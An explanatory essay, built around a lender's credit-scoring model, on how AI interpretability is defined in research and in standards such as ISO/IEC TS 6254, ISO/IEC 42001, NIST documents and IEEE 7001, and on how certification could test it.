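# Certifying AI systems as interpretable: what the standards require and who decides

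## What is certified, and how does certification work?

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, an organisation or a person meets a standard. Manufacturers have long used it to assure distant customers that a boiler or a cable is safe, and some industries require it by law or contract. Buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now want similar assurance about interpretability, which is less tangible than safety. Broadly, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a system behaves as it does, though researchers and standards bodies define it in competing ways.

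A lender might score loan applicants with a computer model that takes about twenty inputs, such as income, existing debts, missed payments and years in the current job, and returns one number. If the lender refuses anyone who scores below 600, an applicant who scores 560 would like to know why they were refused.

### The lender's model

In machine learning, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores fit the records of past loans. Unlike writing scoring rules by hand, this process leaves no written criteria to look up afterwards. The effects of the inputs also depend on one another. A missed payment may matter a great deal for someone with high debts but hardly at all for someone with savings. Twenty inputs make 190 pairs that could interact like this, in addition to groups of three or more.

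Access to the parameters does not solve the problem. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC note in TS 6254, their joint technical specification on explainability, that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible (ISO/IEC, 2025). An applicant who received the lender's whole file would understand the decision no better.

An inherently interpretable model avoids this, because people can follow its own structure. The lender could use a scorecard: start at 650, take off 30 for each missed payment in the last two years, take off 20 if debts exceed half a year's income, and so on down a single page. A clerk with a pencil could work out any score and see which line cost the applicant most. (Two thousand such lines would be another matter.)

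If the lender keeps the complicated model, its staff can analyse the model after training and produce an account of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. One common kind, feature attribution, divides a score among the inputs. If the average applicant scores 620 and this applicant scores 560, the attribution might divide the 60-point gap into minus 45 for missed payments, minus 30 for debts, plus 10 for a steady job and plus 5 for everything else. A widely used method, Shapley values, measures how much the score changes when an input is added to a group of inputs already taken into account, then averages that change over every order in which the inputs could be added. Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so software often estimates the average from a sample.

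A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the complicated one. The developer might feed ten thousand applications to the loan model, record its scores, and train a small decision tree to reproduce the resulting approvals and refusals. A related method, LIME, fits a simple model only to cases that resemble one applicant's. An explanation is faithful only if it matches what drove the output, and a surrogate's explanation may not. If the tree agrees with the loan model on 94 applicants in a hundred, its explanations for the other six are for decisions the lender did not make. Even for the 94, the tree may split applicants by income where the loan model relied on postcode, since the two will usually reach the same answer if rich and poor live in different places.

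In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) list inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the known weaknesses of explanation techniques. They still argue that regulators may have to accept some loss of explainability if a complicated model performs better, provided the firm assesses the risk properly and adds safeguards. The insurance supervisors' guidance they summarise is slightly more cautious, suggesting that a firm could consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

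### Who wants to understand it

The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her and what she could change. The loan officer has to decide whether to rely on the score in this case, and must be able to defend the decision to the applicant. ISO/IEC give the similar example of a judge who wants to know how far to trust one defendant's bail risk score. An auditor needs enough technical evidence about the model as a whole to check the developer's claims. The regulator wants to know whether the lender is obeying the law, including whether the model discriminates unlawfully in ways that no single refusal would reveal. The developer is looking for faults and, unlike the others, can change the model when one is found.

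One explanation will rarely serve all five. A developer can use details of the system's inner workings that would confuse an applicant. For the applicant, ISO/IEC suggest choosing inputs that she can understand and control, and they accept that such an explanation may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the inner workings. Suppose the length of her credit history hurt her application most, but the lender tells her about her debts because she can't change her credit history this year. This advice is useful to her, but it doesn't fully explain the decision, so an auditor would have good reason to reject the same explanation. A certificate that calls a system "understandable" therefore needs to say which audience can understand it.

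### From a law to a certificate

A standard is a document that a committee settles by consensus and a recognised body approves. Unlike a law, it isn't binding by itself, but according to ISO/IEC's rules for drafting standards (2021), legislation or a contract that refers to a standard can require people to follow it. The lender might have to meet a standard because the bank that funds it wrote the standard's number into their agreement.

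The European Union ties standards more closely to law. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. A harmonised standard is one that European bodies write at the Commission's request and that is cited in the EU's Official Journal. The first of these standards for the Act, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

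Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements, and the terms depend on who shows it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) calls a developer's statement about its own product a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the developer hires a consultant to do the checking on its behalf and under its control. A customer who tests a product before buying it is a second party. Only a statement from someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user counts as certification. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

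Suppose the developer of the loan model wants to claim that refused applicants can learn why. A committee has to turn this claim into a requirement and a method for testing it. The requirement could be, for example, that the system shall name the three inputs that lowered the score most for every refusal. The developer then runs the test on a thousand past refusals and files the results with a description of the model. The certifier reads the file, repeats the test on its own sample and reviews whether all the evidence is adequate before making a decision. If the decision is favourable, it issues a certificate with a stated scope, perhaps a single version of the model. It may later repeat parts of the assessment, which is called surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the model no longer meets the requirement. Surveillance matters as much as the first assessment for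 a lender that retrains its model every few months. An accreditation body assesses how the certifier works, but does not assess the loan model itself.

The certifier compares the system with the requirement. The committee decided, well or badly, whether three named inputs amount to understanding when it wrote that requirement. If the attribution method behind those inputs is unreliable, or applicants misread the list, the certificate will be of little use to the person who scored 560, even if everyone after the committee does honest and competent work.

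ISO writes standards but takes no part in the later steps. It says that it does not certify companies or issue certificates. It also says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. A buyer who sees a certificate should therefore ask who issued it and whether the issuer is accredited.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides a real example of this structure. In January 2025 it announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman Compliance, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited, issued the certificate. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also holds a certificate under the standard, for four named services. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, a year after it announced the certificate, produced no findings.

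### A product, an organisation or a person

The loan model, the company that runs it and the auditor who inspects it could each hold a certificate. A product certificate would cover the model itself, usually in a particular version and for a particular use. A personal certificate attests to someone's competence, for instance that an auditor has passed an examination, but it is not evidence about the models she inspects. The certificates that Anthropic and AWS hold are for a management system, which means an organisation's policies, its objectives and the processes it uses to pursue them. The term "AI management system" can be confusing because it refers largely to people, meetings and records, not to an AI system.

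ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires the top management of such an organisation to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and review the results. The organisation itself chooses much of the content, including the scope of the management system, its AI objectives and its criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard also lists controls, which are measures for limiting risks, and the organisation records which ones it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

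An auditor might read in the lender's risk assessment that staff cannot explain individual scores and that, as a remedy, a loan officer reviews every refusal. If the records show that officers do this and the rest of the paperwork is in order, the lender can pass, even though its model is no easier to follow than before. A rival with a one-page scorecard that any clerk could follow would fail if it had no policy, risk assessment or internal audit.

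ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage risks across an organisation rather than examine the details of specific AI applications. A table from NIST, the US standards institute, matches each item in NIST's own AI risk framework to the nearest parts of the standard's final draft. It matches the item "the AI model is explained, validated, and documented" to controls on the origin of data, deployment, technical documentation and information for users. An auditor can confirm that all of these controls exist without learning whether a reader of the documents understands the model.

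The certificate is relevant, but only as indirect evidence. In the introduction to the standard, ISO/IEC note that a lack of explainability can call for different safeguards, so a good auditor has grounds to ask about it. The documents the lender prepares will also help anyone who later examines the model. The certificate does not settle the legal question in Europe. The European standards body CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026, which made it a European standard, but adoption alone did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

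Some assessments examine the model directly. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a system that infers emotions from faces, using a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They rebuilt the system's neural network and found that its data lacked the demographic information they needed to check for fairness. They then changed the data, improved the model and assessed it again. Technical testing also exposed gaps in documentation and uneven performance. The questionnaire has six dimensions, including transparency, but the team had time to assess only reliability and fairness. Even an assessment of the product itself can therefore leave out whether people can understand the system, and a reader has to check the scope to notice. ISO/IEC's vocabulary reserves "certification" for third parties, so the team's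 self-assessment was closer to a declaration.

### Requirements and guidance

A certifier can only work with a standard that contains requirements. ISO/IEC mark these with the word "shall" and define them as objectively verifiable criteria that anyone claiming conformity must meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a developer can ignore and still conform. The drafting rules forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in requirements. They also recommend specifying what a product must achieve rather than how to build it. In their example, a committee should specify the stability and strength tests a table must pass, rather than require four wooden legs.

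Under these rules, a committee could not require a loan model to be "sufficiently understandable", but it could require the system to name three inputs for each refusal, because a tester can check that. The rules push every committee towards narrower requirements like this one.

TS 6254, the specification on explainability, is guidance. Specifications of this type may contain requirements, but ISO and IEC use them when a full international standard is not yet possible, for instance because experts have not reached consensus or the subject is still developing. The stated scope of TS 6254 is to describe methods and advise which ones suit which purpose. ISO/IEC present it as a help to people who must comply with regulation, and a developer could use it to choose between a feature attribution and a surrogate. But a certifier cannot pass or fail a developer on this advice, because choosing an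 unsuitable method breaks no rule.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations that a certifier can audit, while TS 6254 offers advice on understanding a system. A buyer who wants a verdict on the loan model itself also needs a contract or another standard that specifies which explanation the system must give, to whom, and how a tester should check it.

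## What does "interpretable" mean to researchers and in published standards?

A committee has to define "interpretable" before it can write a testable requirement. Researchers had been arguing about what it means for most of a decade when ISO/IEC published TS 6254 in 2025, and several of their disagreements reappear in the standards under other names.

### What researchers mean by it

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. Some meant that people could see how the model itself works. Lipton called this transparency, a word ISO/IEC use quite differently. Others meant that people could get useful information out of a finished model, which is post-hoc explanation.

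Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency in a model. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time, as the clerk with a pencil can do with the lender's one-page scorecard. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. The rule "Take off 30 for each missed payment" meets this test, but a model with only three inputs fails it if one of them is "factor 7", a blend of forty bank-account statistics. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, so it may matter to an auditor but won't help a refused applicant. For simple linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single best solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks in general.

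A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Each line of a two-thousand-line scorecard makes sense, yet nobody could simulate the whole. In a large decision tree, one applicant's file follows a single path from the first question to the verdict, so the clerk can trace that refusal without understanding the rest of the tree. Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a long enough rule list could be harder to follow than a small neural network. He also warned that even a meaningful weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age and weak immunity.

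Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", so a tester would have to study people as well as the model. They argued that the need for interpretability arises when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. Software that sorts letters by postcode can do without explanations, because everyone agrees on what a sorting error is and engineers have studied the problem for years. A lender wants its loans repaid and its applicants treated fairly. It can count repayments but can't reduce fairness to one number, so it has a reason to look at how its model scores applicants.

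Researchers still do not agree on a definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) reports that no universally applicable one exists, and compares four definitions of an explanation from software engineering. Under the definition by Köhl and colleagues, an explanation must make any representative of a target group understand the subject. Under Chazette's, it only has to contribute to the recipient's understanding. Suppose an applicant learns from her refusal letter that her debts played some part, but not how large a part. A tester would find that the letter meets Chazette's definition but probably not Köhl's. Leue and colleagues adopt the weaker wording in their own definition, and add that an explanation should serve a stated goal. None of the four definitions explicitly requires the explanation to be correct. Leue and colleagues propose adding that requirement,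 but only after a separate analysis of what engineers require of explanations.

### Convincing explanations and correct ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. For example, a loan refusal letter that blames missed payments is plausible, but it is faithful only if the missed payments lowered the applicant's score.

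Jacovi and Goldberg argued that testers measuring faithfulness should not ask people how good an explanation seems, because people who can't see the model's workings can only judge whether the explanation matches their expectations. They also argued against scoring explanations by comparing them with ones that experts have written for the same cases. An experienced loan officer and the model may refuse the same applicant on different grounds, and a faithful explanation of the model's decision would then differ from the officer's. Developers of inherently interpretable models, they argued, should also have to demonstrate any claim that a design is faithful by construction.

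They illustrated the danger with a judge who consults a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. If the judge treats the explanation as evidence of how the program reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may do more harm than an obviously bad one, which the judge would ignore.

Plausibility still matters, because a complete printout of the lender's parameters would be perfectly faithful and no use to anyone. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that perfect faithfulness is realistic to demand, because an account short enough to read will leave out some of what a complicated model does. They preferred to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A committee that agrees with them has to decide how much faithfulness is enough and for which inputs. It also needs a way to measure this, which is the purpose of numerical faithfulness scores.

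### Understanding as the ability to answer "what if"

Most of these definitions use the word "understand", or something close to it, without explaining it. The philosopher of science James Woodward made a fairly concrete proposal in *Making Things Happen* (2003), where he argued that a good explanation lets people answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. An explanation of why a bridge fell should let an engineer work out whether it would have stood with thicker cables. On this view, the applicant understands her score of 560 to the extent that she can say how different circumstances would have affected it. Understanding then comes in degrees, since she may be able to answer only some of these questions.

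*Understanding Why* (Hills, 2016) distinguishes understanding why something is true from knowing that it is true. Someone who understands why can follow an explanation, put it in her own words and apply it to similar cases. A loan applicant who is told that her debts lowered her score may know that this is true, but she doesn't yet understand much if she can't judge whether paying off half of them would raise her score enough.

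Kareem Khalifa (2017), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, doubts that understanding requires a special ability, and argues that it comes down to knowing correct explanations in roughly the way a scientist knows them. Right answers also do not prove understanding, because anyone with access to the lender's software could answer every what-if question by typing in new figures, without understanding anything about the model. These objections weaken the proposal more as a theory than as a basis for testing. A tester can take the software away, and an applicant who cannot answer any what-if question has probably not understood her refusal, whether the ability is understanding itself or only a sign of it.

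In such a test, each participant might read the explanation of one refusal, then predict whether the model would approve each of several altered versions of the application. The tester runs the model on those versions and counts the correct predictions. A second group makes the same predictions without an explanation, so that the tester can see what the explanation added, because people can already guess from common sense that paying off debts will help.

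The choice of alterations matters because inputs can interact. Suppose clearing the applicant's missed payments would raise her score from 560 to 575, halving her debts would also raise it to 575, and doing both would raise it to 610. A reader who adds the two gains together expects 590 and another refusal, but the model would approve her. A tester who changed only one input at a time would never notice this mistake. Feature attributions can also mislead the reader. The minus 45 for missed payments in the earlier attribution is an average, so clearing them wouldn't necessarily raise her score by 45 points.

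The test should also include unusual applicants, such as high earners with poor postcodes. Someone who had read only the surrogate tree, which splits by income instead of postcode, would predict most cases well but get these wrong.

### Should anyone require it?

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read, instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. She points out that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader can't tell whether it is right about the case she is looking at.

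Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, though lenders usually defend complicated models as more accurate. Her best-known example is a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It uses age, sex and the number of earlier offences, takes up about four lines, and did about as well on data from a Florida county as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. She also argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to give up some explainability for better performance. If Rudin is right, a lender first has to show that this trade-off exists.

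The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) criticizes the demand for interpretability in *Against Interpretability*. She objects partly to the word, because people define it with terms that are no clearer, such as "understandable" or "not a black box". Her more important argument is that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as assurance that decisions are justified or free of discrimination, and can often pursue those aims directly. A regulator who suspects that the loan model treats women unfairly can compare refusals and defaults for men and women and examine the training records. Reading the model might reveal less, since an innocent-looking input such as part-time work can stand in for sex. Alex John London (2019) makes a related point about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before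 anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts an episode that is evidence against Krishnan's view. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One, a rule-based model, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have killed people. The most accurate model was a neural network, which scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a simpler statistical method scored 0.77. The researchers still chose the simpler method for patients, because they couldn't tell what other rules of this kind the network had learned. Testing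 on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since their records contained the same pattern.

Krishnan could fairly answer that a direct check on how hospitals treated asthmatic patients would have found the fault, and that the rule looked absurd only to people who knew some medicine. But someone would have had to think of asthma first, and a readable model can reveal problems that people had not thought to test for. The episode is also awkward for Rudin, because the readable method of the day was clearly less accurate. Caruana and colleagues later narrowed that gap with a method that produced models doctors could inspect and that were about as accurate as the best of the others.

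Krishnan's position is also weaker from the perspective of the person being assessed. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whose parole board denied him parole based on a COMPAS score. He had found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate the score, but he could not show how much difference it made because the formula was secret. Statistics on the tool's general reliability would not have helped him do so.

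Rudin accepts that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and must be defined for each field, so she partly agrees with Krishnan's complaint about the word. The lack of a general definition need not be a problem for a committee that deals only with credit scoring, which could simply limit the number of lines on a scorecard. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of data like the lender's. Photographs and free text have no ready-made columns, and readable models for them are harder to build.

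For the loan model, Rudin's more modest proposal looks better than either extreme. She suggests that organisations that introduce a black box should have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be. A certifier could check this without settling what interpretability means in general. If the scorecard were nearly as accurate, the lender would need to justify using the black box.

### The vocabulary of TS 6254

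ISO/IEC TS 6254 has both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title, but ISO/IEC adopt "explainability" as the umbrella term. They describe the field as suffering from "a certain terminological inconsistency" and acknowledge that some people call the same concept "interpretability" and use "explainability" for something else, but they decline to draw that distinction. The choice is sensible for a document meant to help readers comply with laws that use either word, though it means a developer cannot look up "interpretability" on its own in the list of definitions.

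ISO/IEC define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. The system doesn't have to produce the reasons itself, so a chart made by an analyst can count as an explanation. Transparency, a separate concept, means that relevant people receive appropriate information about a system, which could include its purpose, data sources and limitations. This information doesn't have to show why the system acted.

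ISO/IEC also distinguish an explanation from an interpretation. An explanation expresses reasons in a form that humans can understand. An interpretation is a person's understanding of those reasons, which may come from watching the system rather than reading anything. A certifier can therefore inspect explanations directly, but has to involve people to find out whether they understand the reasons.

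The word "interpretability" remains in only one term that ISO/IEC define, "intrinsic interpretability". A model has it if its own structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. This is close to what Rudin wants, although ISO/IEC set no limit on size and do not say who must find the model intelligible. ISO/IEC define simulatability as people's ability to process the information provided and apply the criteria mentally to obtain the output. Lipton's version concerns the whole model, whereas a developer could read ISO/IEC's as covering any information she chooses to provide, such as a summary of one decision. Read strictly, "mentally" would also rule out using pencil and paper.

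ISO/IEC more helpfully splits "black box" into two terms. A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is a system that lacks intrinsic interpretability. A one-page scorecard on the lender's private server is closed to applicants but not opaque, so publishing it would let them see how it works. A neural network whose parameters anyone can download is opaque but not closed. Rodríguez faced a closed box, so a simple formula would not have helped him as long as it stayed secret.

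### Rationale and justification

The definition of explanation depends on two other terms, rationale and justification. A rationale is the information on which decisions are based, or the analysis of that information. A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information or analysis that is sufficient to choose a decision over the alternatives. ISO/IEC add that a justification makes no assumption about which causes actually affected the process. An explanation may express either a rationale or a justification. According to ISO/IEC, the "reasons" in the definition of explainability may also be either.

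A different applicant scores 540, below the pass mark of 600. Her debts are 60 per cent of her income, and the lender's written policy allows staff to refuse anyone above 50 per cent. The lender told her, "We refused your application because your debts exceed half your income." An auditor then reruns the model with her debts set to zero, and the score stays at 540. When he restores the debts and changes her postcode to one across the river, the score rises to 615.

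Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of where she lives, but the refusal letter cites her debts. The letter is still an explanation in ISO/IEC's sense, because it expresses, in words she can understand, information sufficient for a refusal under the lender's policy. But that information has nothing to do with how the model reached its score, so if she pays off her debts, the model will refuse her again. If postcodes in her city follow ethnic lines, the letter also omits what a regulator would most want to know, which is that the refusal was based on her address.

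Asking for a rationale instead would only partly solve the problem. Suppose setting her debts to zero had raised the score by 3 points. Her debts would then be a cause that affected the decision process. Because a rationale need only identify "one or more causes", the lender could cite the debts and leave out the cause that accounted for 75 points. A committee that wants faithful explanations would have to require the most important causes and specify how to rank them.

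ISO/IEC's list of thirty defined terms does not include faithfulness. The closest term is behavioural accuracy, the degree to which the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. The debt letter scores well on that measure for this applicant because it leads to a refusal, and the model refused her. Across all applicants, the lender's policy might match the model's decisions 95% of the time without mentioning postcodes.

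There are good reasons to keep justifications in the vocabulary. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a computer may mainly want to know whether the symptoms and test results support it. A sound justification is enough to show that, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. But ISO/IEC list three example objectives for explainability: finding out why a system got a decision wrong, checking that it decided on proper grounds, and giving people more confidence in it. Only a rationale can serve the first two, though a justification can serve the third, even when the confidence is undeserved.

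The committee seems to have been aware of this risk. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 covers "excessive persuasion" in part of an annex on limitations. That draft defines rationale, justification and explanation exactly as the published text does, so the loose wording was not a last-minute mistake. It does little direct harm as long as TS 6254 is only guidance. It would matter more if the lender's bank copied the definition of "explanation" into a contract, because the debt letter would then comply.

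### The same words in other documents

Other standards and guidance distinguish between these concepts differently. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the general AI vocabulary, has separate entries for explainability and transparency. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), the transparency taxonomy, classifies the information that people might need about a system. NIST has published two relevant documents, neither of them binding. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) helps organisations manage risks from AI, and *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips et al., 2021) sets out what a system should do to count as explainable.

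| Document | Explainability or interpretability | Transparency | Must the account match what drove the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The system can express the important factors behind its results in a form people understand | Appropriate information is available to relevant people | Yes, by implication, since the factors must have influenced the results |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Not its subject | As in 22989, with the information sorted by context, system, model and dataset | No |
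| NIST risk framework | Explainability represents the mechanisms of the system; interpretability is the meaning of its output, given its purpose | The extent to which people who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs | For explainability, by implication; for interpretability, no |
| NIST four principles | The system gives evidence or reasons that its intended audience can understand | Not one of the principles | Yes, as a separate principle called explanation accuracy |

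*Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, gives the wording of the 2022 definition in ISO/IEC 22989. The newer definition in TS 6254 improves on it by requiring the audience to be specified, but is less demanding in that it allows reasons to be justifications. The debt letter therefore passes under TS 6254, though it would fail the 2022 definition, which refers to "important factors influencing the AI system results".

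NIST's four principles apply most directly to the letter. The first requires a system to supply some evidence or reasons, which the debt letter does. The second requires the intended audience to understand them, and she does. The third, explanation accuracy, requires the explanation to correctly reflect why the system produced its output, and the letter does not meet it. The fourth, which the other documents' definitions leave out, requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. An auditor of this lender would need to report that the explanation is clear but false, and could do so under NIST's principles because they treat clarity and accuracy as separate requirements.

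The risk framework is more likely to cause confusion. In it, transparency concerns what happened, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why, including what the output means to the user. In this sense, the lender could make the score of 540 interpretable by telling the applicant that it is below 600 and that the lender considers such applicants too likely to default. Rudin would not call the model interpretable on that basis, because the message contains nothing about the model's inputs. A certificate that called a system interpretable without naming the document that defines the term would leave unclear which meaning applied.

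Under ISO/IEC 12792, the lender might compile a long file covering the system's intended purpose, the source of its training data, the type of algorithm, error rates, computing hardware and environmental costs. ISO/IEC also recognise reasons for withholding information, such as protecting proprietary source code or the privacy of the people who labelled the data, and they let an organisation weigh costs and benefits when choosing its level of transparency. The lender therefore largely decides what counts as "appropriate information". Information is "made available" in ISO/IEC 22989 and 12792, but ISO/IEC changed this to "communicated" for TS 6254. A file on a little-known page of the lender's website is available, but few applicants would say that the lender had communicated it to them.

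*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, begins with a dictionary definition of an explanation as the "details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear". It then lists several kinds, including explanations of a decision's rationale, who is responsible for it, the data used and its fairness. A lender could explain responsibility by telling the applicant which department to contact, but she would still not know why the model rejected her application.

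In 2024, Genovesi, Haimerl and other German researchers presented a more systematic comparison, *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, at SAIA, a workshop on assessing AI systems. It covers seven documents, including the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989, an OECD framework and IEEE 7000, a standard on ethics in system design. The researchers asked 24 questions about each document, such as whether it defines transparency and whether it names auditors as an audience. At least two of them read each document. If they disagreed, a larger group decided, marking the answer "unclear" if it could not reach full agreement.

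No two of the seven documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. Three, the OECD framework and two German guidelines, defined it unclearly or not at all. All but IEEE 7000 treated explaining particular outputs as part of transparency, but ISO/IEC later separated the two in TS 6254. Genovesi and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how committees had worked. The committees had mostly listed measures and left the reader to infer the concept, rather than settling on a concept and deriving measures from it.

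The study has acknowledged limits. It was a pilot, the judgements required interpretation, and the documents span 2019 to 2024, when the technology changed a great deal. It did not cover TS 6254 or ISO/IEC 12792, which appeared later, or IEEE 7001, which sets testable levels of transparency. Some disagreement between a law and a design guide is also to be expected, since they serve different purposes.

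All seven documents say that transparency should suit its audience, and all of them include end users. Only four explicitly name testing or auditing organisations. Under the other three, an auditor who asked the lender for permission to rerun the model with a different postcode would have no explicit wording to cite. Only the AI Act and one of the German guidelines clearly address regulators.

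## How can a standard turn the word into a test that a system passes or fails?

Once a committee has agreed on a definition, it still has to tell certifiers what to check, but safety standards often leave this step to the reader. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, 2026) searched four safety publications that apply to self-driving cars for clauses that demand some kind of explanation, and graded each demand as hard, soft or a gap. The publications describe the outcome they require but not how to reach it, so Priyadershi had to interpret their clauses to turn them into testable criteria. Two certifiers who interpreted the clauses differently could reach opposite decisions about the same car.

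A committee can avoid some of this by writing the test into the standard. The standard can limit the model's form, require a document or function, set a threshold for a score, or require people to perform a task.

### Four kinds of requirement

A limit on the model's form is the easiest requirement to check. A standard might allow a loan model at most ten rules, with at most three conditions in each. Reviewers can count these in the model file, and any two reviewers will get the same answer. But a lender could meet the limit with the single rule "refuse if the risk index is above 0.7" and have a neural network in another program calculate the index. The committee could close that loophole by allowing only inputs that appear on the application form or in the credit file. It still wouldn't know whether loan officers can follow ten rules, because the standard doesn't require anyone to ask them.

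A standard can require a document or a function, such as a user manual or a screen that gives a reason for each refused loan. The reviewer then reads the manual, runs a few test applications and checks whether a reason appears. A lender could pass with a 300-page manual that no loan officer has opened and a screen that displays "Application does not meet our lending criteria" for every refusal.

When a standard sets a threshold on a score, the reviewer sees the score and can recompute it if they have access to the model. Suppose the lender must supply a surrogate decision tree that agrees with the loan model on at least 95% of applications. If the model approves 96% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone agrees with it 96% of the time, so it passes without explaining any of the refusals. A careful committee would measure agreement on refusals separately, but other scores have flaws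 that are harder to spot.

A task requirement makes people use the explanation. The standard might demand that loan officers correctly predict the model's decision on 80% of altered applications, as in the what-if test described earlier. The reviewer sees the questions, the answers and an account of how the lender chose the participants. The lender could still cheat by coaching the officers on the same twenty cases it later uses in the test, asking only about changes whose effect is common sense, or testing its own analysts when the explanation is meant for applicants. Even an honest result holds only for the version of the model the officers saw, so the lender would have to repeat the study after retraining.

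Only the task requirement measures anything people do, and it is the slowest and most expensive to check. ISO/IEC's drafting rules don't favour it, because a reviewer can verify a rule count or the presence of a manual just as objectively. A committee could write a stronger test by combining requirements. It could require the system to name three inputs for each refusal, have the tester rerun the model to check whether those inputs lowered the score most, and have a sample of applicants predict what would reverse the decision. A lender would find it much harder to pass this combined test with a model that nobody understood.

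### The levels of IEEE 7001

Compliance with IEEE 7001, the international engineers' association's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, depends mainly on whether the required documents, functions and procedures are present. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It is still active and free to access. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the thinking behind the draft, then called P7001. Alan Winfield chaired the group that wrote the draft.

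The standard covers any system, physical or not, that can make its own decisions in response to data. Winfield and colleagues list loan recommendation systems, drones, toys and chatbots as examples. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the published version in similarly broad terms, so the standard would cover the lender's model.

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines called for transparency, and they complain that each set has its own vague definition. Their draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to the recipient. In the draft, explainability is the extent to which non-experts can access the system's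 internal state and decision-making. This makes it part of transparency, whereas ISO/IEC TS 6254 treats the two as separate concepts.

Winfield and colleagues use "honest" to mean neither false nor deceptive. The letter that gave an applicant's debts as the reason for a refusal based on her postcode would therefore not count as transparency, although it passes as an explanation under TS 6254.

The draft names five groups of stakeholders. Two are non-experts: users and the general public, including bystanders. The other three are safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists essentially the same five for the published standard, but with "expert advisors" in litigation or administrative proceedings in place of the lawyers. Developers and operators are not on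 the list because they have to supply the transparency.

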